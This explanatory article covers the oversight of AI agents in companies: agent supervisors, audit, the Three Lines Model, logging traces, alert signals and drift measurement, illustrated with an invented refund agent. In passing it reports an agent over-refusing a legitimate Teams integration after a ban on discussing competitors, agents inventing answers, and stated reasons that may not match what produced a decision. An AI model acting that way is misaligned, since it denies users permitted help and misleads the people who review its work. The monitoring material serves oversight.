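# Who oversees AI agents in organisations: agent supervisors, AI auditors, and their relation to audit and compliance

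## AI agents at work and how organisations already check work

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies now let agents issue refunds, change code and move records without a person approving each step, and this practice has led to two roles. The agent supervisor is the person accountable for an agent's daily work, who sets its limits and can stop it. Some firms call this person an "agent manager" or "agent boss". The AI auditor is a person or firm that independently examines an AI system and the way people oversee it. Organisations that add these roles already have ways of checking work, most of them designed for human staff and predictable software.

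### Agents, chatbots and scripts

A chatbot asked about a late parcel explains the returns policy and leaves the rest to a clerk. Conventional automation can act, but it follows a path that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as paying the customer if the order is less than 30 days old and the item costs less than the limit. An agent receives a goal, such as settling the customer's request, and works out the steps itself. It may read the email, look up the order, compare it with the delivery record, pay the customer and write back, and it may reorder or skip steps for the next customer. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) makes much the same distinction between earlier AI systems, which made recommendations for people to act on, and agents, which make purchases, send messages and modify systems directly.

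Vendors use the label "agent" more loosely than this. CIO Dive, a trade news site, has reported on vendors rebranding assistants, chatbots and process automation as agents "without substantial agentic capabilities". A company's count of its agents may therefore include some scripts that are not agents.

An auditor can check the 30-day script by reading its rule, but nobody can check an agent that way. An overseer can instead read the agent's trace, the ordered record of what it received, what it read, which tools it called and what resulted. One good result does not guarantee the next, because models usually generate text with some random sampling, and a small change in the customer's wording or in the records the agent retrieves can change its decision. The overseer therefore has to think about an agent's error rate, whereas a single successful test of a script is good evidence of how it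 will handle later cases.

An agent also has access rights, much as an employee has keys and a signing limit. These rights allow its errors to do damage, but the company can restrict them in ways that hold whatever the model generates. If the payment system rejects every refund above a cap, the agent cannot issue a larger one even if it misreads an email. Instructing the agent to respect the cap is much weaker protection.

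The speed of AI agents also makes their work hard to check. In an invented example, a retailer's refund agent handles 20,000 requests a month. It can refuse a request, pay up to a fixed sum, or escalate the case to a person with authority to decide. Each month it decides 20 cases wrongly, either paying customers who had no claim under the retailer's rules or refusing customers who did. Nobody has noticed these errors, which affect one case in a thousand. Little in the retailer's ordinary figures would reveal them, since overpaid customers rarely complain and the monthly total barely moves. If a person spent three minutes on each case, reading all of them would take 1,000 hours a month, roughly the full-time work of six or seven people. Checking every case could therefore take as much labour as having clerks handle the refunds.

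### How many organisations use agents

The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) described a similar customer-service agent in a 23 September article on the people who supervise agents. The article gave three figures to show why this work is growing. In a KPMG survey, 54% of organisations were deploying agents and 63% required human validation of agents' output. In a Deloitte survey, 21% of leaders reported mature governance for agents. All three figures appear in the firms' own publications, but each covers less than the article suggests.

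The 54% and the 63% come from KPMG's press release of 31 March, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). Between 17 February and 17 March, KPMG surveyed 237 executives and business leaders at US organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, so the figures don't cover smaller firms, such as a mid-sized one with a single agent and no risk department. The slides for the same quarter, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), break the 54% down into 40% scaling or deploying agents, 9% orchestrating them and 6% developing multi-agent systems (the parts add up to 55% because of rounding). Some of the 6% may have nothing running yet.

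The 63% figure is less reliable, because the slides give 57% for respondents who take an approach to agent risk in which a human validates outputs "but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". KPMG does not explain the difference. The wording matters more than the six-point gap. At the invented retailer, a clerk could approve the agent's final decisions without ever seeing which order records the agent read, and that would count as validation in the survey. It is also unclear from the wording whether the clerk looks at every decision or only some of them.

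Growth looks less steady in later quarters. KPMG's June release, *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), put deployment at 53%, while the share of organisations orchestrating several agents across workflows had doubled from 9% to 18%. The June slides, also titled *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), put validation without step-by-step oversight at 52% among 204 respondents, and 43% counted human oversight skills, such as knowing when to escalate, among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. In September KPMG reported a rise to 62%, but some of that rise may come from a change of wording, because its page describes the group both as deploying agents and as "building, testing, or deploying" them. Companies that are still testing agents have little exposure to their risks yet.

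Of the 2,110 leaders in 20 countries surveyed for KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), 32% were deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% were orchestrating several. These results are broadly similar to those of the American survey.

Deloitte's survey was earlier and broader, covering 3,235 people from director level upwards in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All were directly involved in their companies' AI work, so the 21% who reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents were partly assessing their own work. The 21% is also a share of all the companies surveyed, only 23% of which used agents at least moderately. A company that barely uses agents has little reason to have mature governance for them, so the figure doesn't show how many heavy users lack it. Exame also reports that the survey identified gaps in clear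 limits, real-time monitoring and records of actions, but Deloitte's text presents these as recommendations and gives no percentages for them. Deloitte's accompanying interviews include one AI leader who discovered that their company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

Both firms have an interest in these results, because a finding that most companies lack governance gives those companies a reason to hire consultants. KPMG sells audit, tax and advisory services, and CIO Dive noted that both KPMG and Deloitte offer agentic AI products. Deloitte has since reused the 21% figure in a paper with Google on scaling agents. The numbers may still be sound. The surveys are fairly good evidence that around half of large US companies were using agents in some form by spring 2026, and that a person commonly checks an agent's results without following its steps.

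### Control, compliance, assurance and audit

Deloitte advises companies to build agent governance into their existing risk and oversight structures and to avoid parallel "shadow" functions. The terms used in those structures can be illustrated by how the retailer's refund desk worked before it had an agent.

An internal control is a rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent or detect error and misconduct. At the refund desk, a clerk could pay small sums alone, a large refund needed a manager's signature, and a weekly report listed customers with unusually many claims. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association with more than 265,000 members, defines internal control as "processes designed to provide reasonable confidence over the achievement of objectives". Confidence can only be "reasonable" because controls cost money and no organisation can be certain of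 preventing every error. Twenty wrong refunds in 20,000 do not prove that the retailer's controls are bad. The retailer might have accepted that rate, but it never made that decision because it does not know the rate.

Compliance means following the laws and rules that apply to the organisation. For refunds, these would include consumer and data-protection law. Compliance is also the name of the department that interprets those rules, trains staff and watches for breaches.

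Assurance is an evidence-based statement about whether internal controls function, made by someone who is not responsible for the work. If the head of the refund desk truthfully reports that everything is in order, her report is useful to her superiors, but it is not assurance because she runs the desk.

Internal audit is the function inside an organisation that gives the board and senior management assurance and advice. Its staff might pull a selection of past refunds, compare each with the policy and report how many fail. The IIA acknowledges that not every organisation must have an internal audit function. External audit usually means an outside firm's examination of the annual accounts on behalf of shareholders and others who rely on them. An external auditor looks for errors large enough to mislead a reader of those accounts, and errors in 20 small refunds a month will almost never be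 that large. An organisation can hire an outside firm to examine other things, including an AI system, but that is a separate engagement with its own scope. A clean opinion on the accounts is therefore almost no evidence that the refund agent decides correctly.

### The Three Lines Model

The IIA's Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe how these functions divide their responsibilities. The first line is management and the staff who do the work. They are responsible for its risks and run its controls. The second line is specialists, typically in risk or compliance, who advise and monitor the people doing the work and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board so that managers cannot easily suppress findings about themselves. External auditors are outside all three lines.

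The idea is older than the IIA's version. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and critique from a vendor of risk-management software, the British financial regulator observed in 2003 that many firms already used "three lines of defence". Two European associations set out the model in guidance in 2010, and the IIA spread it worldwide with a paper in 2013. The IIA dropped the word "defence" in its next version (2020), partly because critics had objected that a business has to take risks as well as guard against them.

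The current text, *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*, dates from 8 July 2026. According to IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026), it replaces a 2024 paper. That paper is the 2020 one with an updated glossary. The three lines are unchanged. Doug Mims of CRI, an accounting firm that sells internal audit services, writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that the revision keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence, coordination and implementation. The revision also separates assurance, which judges whether controls work, from advice, which suggests how to improve them.

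The IIA's *Statements of Position* page names the board as the primary audience of the new text and stresses coordination among the lines, including reliance on one another's work. It also reaffirms that when a chief audit executive, the head of internal audit, takes on second-line duties such as running risk management, the organisation must protect the independence of its audit function. That independence would also be at risk if the retailer asked its internal auditors to design the refund agent's limits and, a year later, to assess them.

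The Three Lines Model remains a set of principles that each organisation fits to its own size and risks. A society of governance professionals had asked for this during the consultation, urging the IIA to avoid anything that companies might read as prescriptive (Morrison, 2026, *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model*). The IIA favours closer coordination, which it calls integrated assurance, but this is "not a structural requirement" in the new statement, as quoted in the IIA's newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). The newsletter also cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. In that survey, 9% reported a mature integrated assurance effort, and 60% had not begun or were at an early stage.

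The governance writer Norman Marks thinks the drawbacks of this flexibility outweigh its benefits. The 2013 paper listed examples of second-line functions, including security, quality, inspection and compliance. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks points out that the 2026 text lists none and defines the second line as roles that "provide specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". An information security team fits that definition, but it also designs and operates controls, which is first-line work. The same is true of finance and many other functions. Marks ends by asking what decision by a board or senior manager the model would change.

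Marks also sees a shift since 2020, from specialists who oversee management to specialists who support it. But he seems to be working from a summary of the 2020 paper, and Protecht finds no material difference between the two versions. Protecht objects instead that the new statement gives internal audit the job of integrating assurance, which Protecht's author has done from the second line and thinks fits better there. Both the IIA and Protecht have an interest in who gets that job, since the IIA represents internal auditors and Protecht sells software to risk teams. Marks's objection matters more for companies that use agents, because a new team that reads agents' traces and adjusts their permissions would belong to two lines at once, and a board could not tell from the model whether to count that team's reports as independent.

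The agent supervisor belongs to the first line. At the retailer, this is the manager who sets the refund cap, handles the cases that the agent escalates and answers for the result, however carefully she watches the agent. Compliance, risk and security staff belong to the second line and may, for instance, check whether the agent's refusals breach consumer law. An AI auditor employed in internal audit belongs to the third line and reports to the board on whether the manager's supervision would have caught the 20 wrong decisions. An AI auditor from an outside firm is outside the three lines, like the external auditor of the accounts. Some companies place accountability further from the work. When KPMG asked in spring 2026 who was accountable for business decisions that AI informs or executes, 34% of respondents named a particular top executive, 32% the chief executive or executive committee,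 and 14% the leader of a business unit.

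## The agent supervisor: duties from first assignment to shutdown

The manager of the fictional retailer's refund desk is now responsible for an AI agent as well as clerks. Companies have not settled on a name for this part of her job, and two of the names in use come from people who sell agents.

### "Agent boss" and "agent manager"

Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025), a yearly report based on a survey and data from the company's own software, used the term "agent boss" in April 2025 for someone who "builds, delegates to and manages agents". Microsoft expected every worker to become one, so the term described a skill more than a job. The same announcement introduced new features for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, including a store for agents. Of the business leaders surveyed, 36% expected their teams to be managing agents within five years, and 78% were considering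 hiring for new AI roles. Both figures are about intentions, and "new AI roles" covers far more than supervision. A companion sheet for small businesses, Microsoft's *2025 Work Trend Index Highlights the Rise of Frontier Firms* (2025), used more specific titles. An "AI Workforce Manager" would lead a mixed team of people and agents, and an "AI Agent Specialist" would design and improve the agents.

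Srinivasan and Wei (2026) argued for a distinct management role in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, published in Harvard Business Review on 12 February. They describe agent managers as leaders responsible for how agents learn, perform and work safely alongside people, and compare them with the product managers who emerged during the software revolution. Wei's Salesforce author page, *Vivienne Wei*, gives her title as chief operating officer of Agentforce, the platform under whose name Salesforce sells agents. Some of the article's examples also come from Salesforce. The advice makes agents look more expensive, because a buyer would also have to pay a manager, but it could ease a worry that might otherwise stop the sale.

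PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, a news report on the article, describes the problem the role is meant to solve. When an agent makes a bad decision, the developer, business unit, IT department and risk team can each regard it as someone else's responsibility. The agent manager would set performance measures, check outputs for accuracy and bias, "audit" decisions against policy and oversee retraining when performance drifts. This "audit" would not count as assurance, because the manager is responsible for the agent's work.

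### The support agent at Salesforce

Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes this work in detail. It is partly advertising, since it concerns the company's own product, but it includes several failures. Zachary Stauber, a senior director, helped launch an agent that answers customers' questions on the Salesforce help site. His team's work includes writing prompts, experimenting with models and evaluating whether the agent does what the company wants, according to Salesforce's *Zachary Stauber*.

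In the first week, in autumn 2024, the launch team offered the agent to only 10% of logged-in users. This produced fewer than 150 conversations, few enough for people to read them all. Stauber's colleague Emily Winslow spent hours each day reading transcripts in the early weeks. The team found that the agent mistook customers' mentions of the product "live chat" for requests to speak to a human engineer.

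In another conversation, the agent recommended a competitor's product. The team told it not to discuss competitors, and it then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The team replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest. This may suit a help desk, but a refund agent could reasonably interpret the same instruction as grounds to refuse valid claims, since every refusal saves the company money. An auditor would also struggle to test whether a decision had followed the instruction.

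Other failures came from the documents the agent consulted. It used release notes from 2018 to answer a question about a recent update, and the team eventually deleted material that nobody had used for a year. Salesforce adds, in a separate account, that an agent that finds two conflicting answers may try to reconcile them and make up a third. Much of the supervisor's work was therefore ordinary editing of help pages.

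Ten months after launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and resolving about 85% of them, by Salesforce's count. The team tracks resolutions, escalations, response times and volume on a scorecard. Salesforce does not define a resolved conversation, so the count could include customers who gave up. It would also include wrong answers that customers believed, unless somebody checked them.

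### Before the agent starts

The supervisor first writes the agent's mandate, which states what the agent is for and what it must not handle. At the retailer, she receives the refund policy, a set of past cases and her employer's reasons for wanting an agent. She decides that the agent may settle claims on orders less than 30 days old but must escalate any claim that involves an injury or suspected fraud. She also has to define both paying invalid claims and refusing valid ones as wrong decisions. If the mandate mentions only losses, an agent that refuses valid claims will seem to be doing well. She files the mandate with her name and the date so that an auditor can later compare it with what the agent did.

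Many advisers call this document a job description. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. Some evidence suggests that this comparison can do harm. The consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith would still call agents teammates but add clearer standards. A supervisor could also write the job description without calling the agent an employee.

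The supervisor next decides what access the agent needs, once the IT department has told her which systems it can connect. The refund agent has to read orders and delivery records, and to pay up to $100 to the card the customer used. It does not need to change bank details, and without that permission a fraudulent email cannot trick it into sending money to a new account. She records each permission with the reason for it and a review date. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) gives IT the job of managing agents' identities and permissions. This arrangement prevents a supervisor under pressure from widening an agent's access alone.

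An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts. To decide where to put these gates, the supervisor needs a list of the agent's possible actions, showing how much harm a mistake in each could do and whether anyone could undo it. In *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One*, published by Salesforce, the company's AI architect Kathy Baxter similarly advises concentrating checks on error-prone tasks, subjective judgements and irreversible actions. For instance, the refund agent might prepare a payment above $100, but a clerk would have to release it.

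A stopping condition halts the whole agent. The supervisor might set one for when refunds in any hour reach three times their usual total, and another for when the agent loses its connection to the order database. She has to decide who can stop the agent when she is away and who will handle the waiting customers, because staff will hesitate to stop an agent if nobody can take over its work. She records the thresholds, who gave each approval and what that person saw. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security firm eSentire says a company should also be able to reconstruct from the agent's own records who or what started the work, which evidence and tools the agent used, what it changed and which checks it passed.

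### While the agent works

Once the agent is running, the supervisor receives its traces, customers' complaints, daily totals and alerts from automated monitors (software that reads the agent's records), and decides which cases to open. At Asymbl, a Salesforce customer that sells technology for combining human and AI workers, sales staff read one agent's emails line by line every week. The refund agent decides too many cases for the supervisor to read them all. If she reads only the cases that led to complaints, she will find claims the agent wrongly refused but miss those it wrongly paid, so she also needs to read some cases chosen at random. She should record the correct decisions as well as the errors, because she needs both to estimate an error rate.

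The supervisor has to check how the agent reached its decision as well as the result. Baxter regards an agent that gets the right outcome by the wrong process as a liability. The refund agent might consult the wrong order and still pay the right sum because both orders cost the same, but that mistake could give the next customer the wrong refund.

Some cases reach the supervisor by escalation. She should receive the customer's request, the records the agent read and its reason for stopping. Salesforce passes the earlier conversation to the human engineer so that the customer does not have to repeat it, and it treats swearing and other signs of frustration as grounds for a handoff. It sensibly does not count an escalation as a failure, because an agent under pressure to escalate less would have to guess more. At the retailer, the supervisor decides whether to pay and records why. If several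 similar cases arrive, she also checks whether the mandate has a gap. Escalations do not reveal every problem. None of the 20 wrong decisions each month reached her this way, because the agent settled those cases itself.

When the supervisor finds an error, she has to find its cause before she changes anything. Baxter asks whether the fault is in the data, the model or the context. If last year's Christmas returns policy is still in the agent's folder, new instructions may not help, but deleting the old policy will. If the instructions are at fault, she rewrites them and tests the new version on past cases before using it. The test should include cases the agent already handled correctly, because Salesforce's ban on discussing competitors fixed one answer and spoiled another. She keeps the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the test results. Without these records, someone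 investigating a refund from March couldn't tell which instructions the agent had at the time.

### Changing the agent's authority and shutting it down

After some months the supervisor may consider raising the agent's limit from $100 to $200. She has its error rate, the results of her own reading and perhaps a request from her superiors to move faster. Salesforce's launch team had planned a cautious, staged rollout, but a few weeks after the launch chief executive Marc Benioff told them they were too conservative. Mistakes had become rare by then, so he may have been right. The refund manager should still be careful, because a good record on $100 refunds is weaker evidence about $200 refunds, which are more attractive to fraudsters and may involve different products.

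She might raise the limit for one product category and leave the rest alone. She records the evidence, the new limit and the result that would make her reverse the change. Reducing the agent's authority should take less paperwork, because a supervisor who sees something strange needs to be able to lower the limit at once and investigate afterwards. A new version of the underlying model is also a reason to lower the limit temporarily, since her earlier results came from the old version.

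The published accounts cover retirement in much less detail. PYMNTS mentions in passing that companies must sometimes decommission agents, and Salesforce ends its account with plans for expansion. The retailer might retire an agent because it has bought a better one, changed its refund policy or found too many errors. The supervisor then decides on a date and on who will take the open cases. IT has to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions, along with any scheduled tasks that could start it again. She should confirm that IT has done this, because otherwise the agent could still pay refunds with nobody supervising it. The retailer also has to keep the traces for as long as customers can dispute the agent's decisions.

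### How software developers oversee agents

Most of the accounts so far are advice or come from companies describing their own success. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who use agents to write and change software. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Most participants were experienced programmers, and 12 of the 17 used agents daily. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and 12 participants also worked there. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk, partly because of confidentiality agreements.

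The participants described four kinds of oversight. The first is control beforehand, such as writing standing instructions or listing files that the agent may never delete. Some participants spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. The second is joint planning, in which the developer works out a design with the agent and they divide the task into small pieces. One participant sometimes wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. The third, live monitoring, was rare and involved watching the agent work and interrupting it. The fourth, review afterwards, was discussed most and included reading the changed code and running tests on it. The researchers acknowledge that they influenced these categories by asking what people did before, during and after the agent's work.

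Each kind of oversight had its difficulties. One participant could not configure his agent because another team had set it up. When planning, developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed, since it could miss requirements that a colleague would take for granted. Those who noticed an agent going wrong partway through a task often failed to redirect it, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. In review, participants struggled to understand code they had not written. They also had to reread all of it after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

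To cope, they took shortcuts when they reviewed the work:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects that they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language that he had not known a month earlier.

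One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement offers some reassurance, but two agents that use similar models may make the same mistake. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because agents are too fast and complex to check exhaustively. They may be right, but they relied on interviews and did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

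Working without live monitoring, as the participants did, is also harder with refunds. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, some of which took less than a minute, and they could usually review the code before it reached customers, so their review worked much like an approval gate. At the retailer, the money has already gone by the time the supervisor reads the case. She also has no tests she can run to check within seconds whether a refund was right. She therefore needs access limits and approval gates before payment to prevent some of the errors that developers can leave until review.

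### A separate job or an added duty

Salesforce has people whose main job is to look after its support agent, and it later hired a conversation designer to improve the agent's tone. Asymbl, which has about 170 human staff and 200 agents, relies more on people who also do other work. The sales staff who review the sales agent's emails also sell, and the chief executive meets every Monday with the agent that oversees his weekly briefing. The bank BNY has had "digital employees" since 2025. Its chief information officer told Ferrazzi and Smith that accountability always remains with people, but did not say which post holds it.

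Suzanne Livingston, who runs IBM's platform for building and managing agents, expects existing managers to keep the role. In *Managing AI Agents* (Wig), she gives the example of a human resources employee who is still responsible for the process for transferring staff and oversees the agents that carry it out. According to the article, this is not yet happening at scale. Livingston also describes building agents and then evaluating them herself. Builders know where their agents are likely to fail, but they may be slow to conclude that their own design was a mistake.

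A specialist would have more time to read traces and would learn faster how agents go wrong. The refund manager knows which claims are plausible and is already responsible for the money. The specialist could maintain instructions and tests while the manager sets limits and decides hard cases. Salesforce does something similar by having its support engineers analyse poor answers and suggest improvements. If two people divide the work, each may assume the other is reading the cases. But a manager who is given supervision on top of her existing duties may have no time for it.

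Asana, which sells work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025. ITPro reports that a third did not know whom to contact when a problem with AI arose. Among those who managed agents, six in ten said that confidently wrong outputs made their jobs harder. ITPro also cites a 2025 Wharton business school report, which found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI, such as a chief AI officer.

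ITPro presents the Wharton figure as support for Asana's, but the two measure different things. Having a chief AI officer doesn't determine whether a company's refund clerks know whom to call, since that person may be their refund manager. Asana's question is more useful for daily supervision, although the answers depend on what workers know about their own companies.

In its 2026 report, Microsoft treats the matter as unsettled and urges companies to decide who reviews an agent's performance and who may change its workflows. In the survey of 20,000 workers behind the report, only 26% of even the most advanced AI users said their team's agent workflows, handoffs to people and quality standards were documented and repeatable, compared with 19% of other respondents. As GeekWire noted, the survey excluded people who do not use AI at work, so it gives little evidence about companies that are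 just starting.

None of these accounts contains evidence that a dedicated supervisor improves results. The headline of the PYMNTS report promises productivity gains from strong oversight, but the text contains no measurements of them. Asymbl, which has its own technology to sell, claims that its agents had a productivity impact of $5 million in 2025 and credits close supervision, but it offers no comparison with less supervised agents. Salesforce also gives no comparison for its 85% resolution rate. A fair test would run the same refund agent at two similar desks, one with a dedicated supervisor and one where the existing manager took on the duty. Someone independent of both desks would then count the wrong refunds that each missed.

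## The signals that overseers watch

A signal is a measured feature of an agent's behaviour or results that may show a problem. For the refund manager, it might be a jump in complaints or a payment on an order too old to refund. Practitioners do not agree on which features to measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from 87 papers and three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another did not know what the plan was if a monitor found something odd.

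### An inventory with a named owner

Overseers can watch only the agents they know exist. In the TechTarget interview *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum explains why a company's usual IT records miss agents. An agent that runs on a schedule inside another firm's software has no network address of its own and isn't listed in the company's equipment inventory. It may also use an employee's credentials, so the access records show only the employee. Baum traces unlisted agents to developers who build them for real work, then change jobs and forget to turn them off; departments that connect them to outside tools without telling anyone; and software vendors that add them to products the company already uses, often switched on by default. Baum runs Roval, which sells software for governing agents, so he gains if companies worry about this.

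An inventory lists every agent with its owner, its permissions and the systems it can reach. The refund agent's entry would name the refund manager and her deputy, summarise the mandate, and give the current versions of the model and the instructions. Baum would add ratings for the risk of the agent's intended work and for its "blast radius", the damage its access would allow if something went wrong. The agent handles about 667 requests a day and can pay up to $100 on each, so its blast radius is at most about $67,000 a day. Raising the limit to $200 would double that figure, however good the agent's record is.

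Naming one owner is harder when an agent's work crosses departments. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article for IBM, which sells agent tools, gives an example from James Cook, a senior partner at IBM. An employee asks an agent about parental leave, and the agent explains the policy, calculates the employee's entitlement, suggests a plan and starts the request. If it gets something wrong, the owner could be human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. The organisation should choose one of them before the agent starts, because an alert sent to all four may get no response.

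### What a trace records

An overseer checks the inventory to see what an agent is allowed to do and the trace to see what it did. This invented trace covers one of the 20 wrong decisions the refund agent made in a month.

| Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Case opened | Case 88213, started by a customer's email; model version of 2 May; instructions version 14 |
| 10:02:12 | Request | The headphones in order 7713 have stopped working and the customer wants a refund |
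| 10:02:14 | Order lookup | Input: order 7731. Result: headphones, $64, delivered 12 days ago |
| 10:02:16 | Policy search | Result: returns policy of 1 March, which covers orders less than 30 days old |
| 10:02:19 | Decision | Pay $64. Stated reason: faulty item, order less than 30 days old |
| 10:02:20 | Payment | $64 to the original card, through the refund agent's own account. Result: accepted |
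| 10:02:22 | Reply | Email to the customer confirming the refund |

The customer wrote about order 7713, but the agent looked up order 7731, a later purchase of the same headphones by the same person. Order 7713 had arrived 47 days earlier, so the claim was too old. A clerk who saw only the decision and the stated reason would have approved the payment, because both look sound. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the order number in the request with the one in the lookup.

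An overseer can use the version numbers to find every other case that the agent decided under the same instructions. The lookup results show whether the agent had good evidence. If the order system had returned a false delivery date, the fault would lie in that system. The account name shows that the agent made the payment, which nobody could tell if the agent shared a login with the clerks. The times show whether a payment went out before or after a person approved it.

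The agent's stated reason for a decision is the weakest evidence in the trace. The model generates it as text, just as it generates the email to the customer, and a plausible reason may have little to do with what produced the decision. An overseer should check it against the records of the order and payment systems.

Some products already keep records like this. *The flight recorder* (ArunBlobeater, 2026) describes AgentDBA, the author's own agent for looking after databases. For each decision, AgentDBA records who made it, the reason given, the result and how long it took. The author uses these records to replay an 11.2-second check of a test server. AgentDBA keeps the records in its own database, which is convenient for a supervisor, but an auditor would also want a copy that neither the agent nor the supervisor could change.

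In January 2026, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework explains how to decide what to log and how to set thresholds for alerts, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*. LatticeFlow, a vendor that has turned the framework into a list of controls, names three layers to log: the exchange between user and agent, the exchange between agent and tools, and the model's reasoning. The retailer's trace covers the first two well but has only the stated reason for the third.

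A full trace also contains a customer's name, purchases and complaints. In workshops run by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how to review such logs without invading people's privacy. The retailer might let the supervisor open full traces but give the people who build its monitors copies without names.

### Signals by kind

Overseers watch five kinds of signals: the agent's authority, its conduct, its results, its drift from a baseline, and the response of the people around it. The thresholds below are invented for the refund agent. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on what a system is for, so a real company would set thresholds from its own agent's history.

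| Kind | Measure | Threshold for an alert | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Access requests that a system denies, per day | More than 5 | IT has changed a password and the agent still has the old one |
| Authority | Payments on orders too old for the mandate | Any | The retailer has extended its returns period for Christmas |
| Conduct | Tools the agent has not used in the past 30 days | Any | IT has connected a new courier |
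| Conduct | Identical tool calls in one case | More than 5 | The courier's website is down and the agent keeps trying |
| Conduct | Total refunds per hour | 3 times the usual total | A manufacturer has recalled a product |
| Conduct | Cost of running the model, per case | Twice the usual median | Customers have started attaching photographs |
| Results | Decisions that staff later reverse, per week | More than 1% | A manager is making goodwill payments |
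| Results | Complaints per 1,000 decisions | Twice the usual rate | A postal strike has delayed parcels |
| Drift | Change in the mix of decisions since a baseline | Index above 0.05 (explained below) | Customers are returning unwanted Christmas presents |
| Human response | Cases the agent escalates | Below 5% or above 15% | A new product has a confusing guarantee |
| Human response | Agent's proposals that clerks override | Twice the usual rate | A new clerk reads the policy more strictly |
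| Human response | Payments above $100 that clerks approve | More than 99% in a month | The agent's proposals are good |

A denied request is a useful signal about an agent's authority because it shows that a control worked and that the agent tried something outside its permissions. Overseers can learn much less from an absence of denials, because an agent with access to everything is never refused, however far it strays from its task.

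Signals about conduct arrive early because a monitor can count tool calls without checking whether the agent's decision was right. For the same reason, they are weak evidence that a decision was wrong. Most new tools and busy hours have ordinary explanations, and the headphone case would not have raised any of these alerts because the agent used its normal tools once each, at a normal cost.

Results are closest to what the retailer cares about, but they come late, and customers rarely complain about overpayments like the headphone refund. To check whether a postal strike explains a rise in complaints, the supervisor can look at complaints about cases that clerks handled without the agent. If those have doubled too, the agent is probably not the cause.

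The signals about human response measure the overseers as much as the agent. If clerks approve 99% of the large payments, the agent may be very good or the clerks may have stopped reading. The time they spend on each payment helps to show which, since nobody can check an order, a delivery record and a policy in four seconds. Similarly, if escalations fall, the agent may have learned from better instructions to settle cases it used to pass on, or it may now be guessing. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six broader categories, one of which covers how people and systems interact. That category made up a larger share of the comments in their workshops than of the literature, and they suggest that researchers may have neglected it.

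### Measuring drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in an agent's behaviour compared with a period that the company has chosen as its baseline. A common measure is the population stability index, which lenders use to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those for whom they built a scoring model. The retailer sorts the agent's decisions into groups and compares each group's share in the new period with its share in the baseline:

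Index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total and an unchanged mix gives zero. Suppose the retailer moves the refund agent to a new version of its model in June and compares that month with April.

| Decision | April (baseline) | June | Contribution to the index |
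|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 25% | 35% | 0.0336 |
| Pay | 65% | 60% | 0.0040 |
| Escalate | 10% | 5% | 0.0347 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0723 |

Lenders usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The refund agent counts as stable by that convention, yet in June it refused 2,000 more customers than it would have at April's rate. With 20,000 cases a month, chance cannot explain a shift of that size. The retailer therefore needs a lower threshold, and one of 0.05 would trigger an alert.

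The supervisor cannot tell from the index whether the change is bad, because the old version may have paid claims that it should have refused. She has to read some of the new refusals to find out. Rare errors also barely affect the index. If the wrong decisions doubled from 20 to 40, the shares would move by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

If the retailer compared each month with the month before, refusals could rise by one point a month for a year without triggering an alert. Using April as the baseline for every month would show the whole rise, provided somebody had checked that the agent's work was acceptable then.

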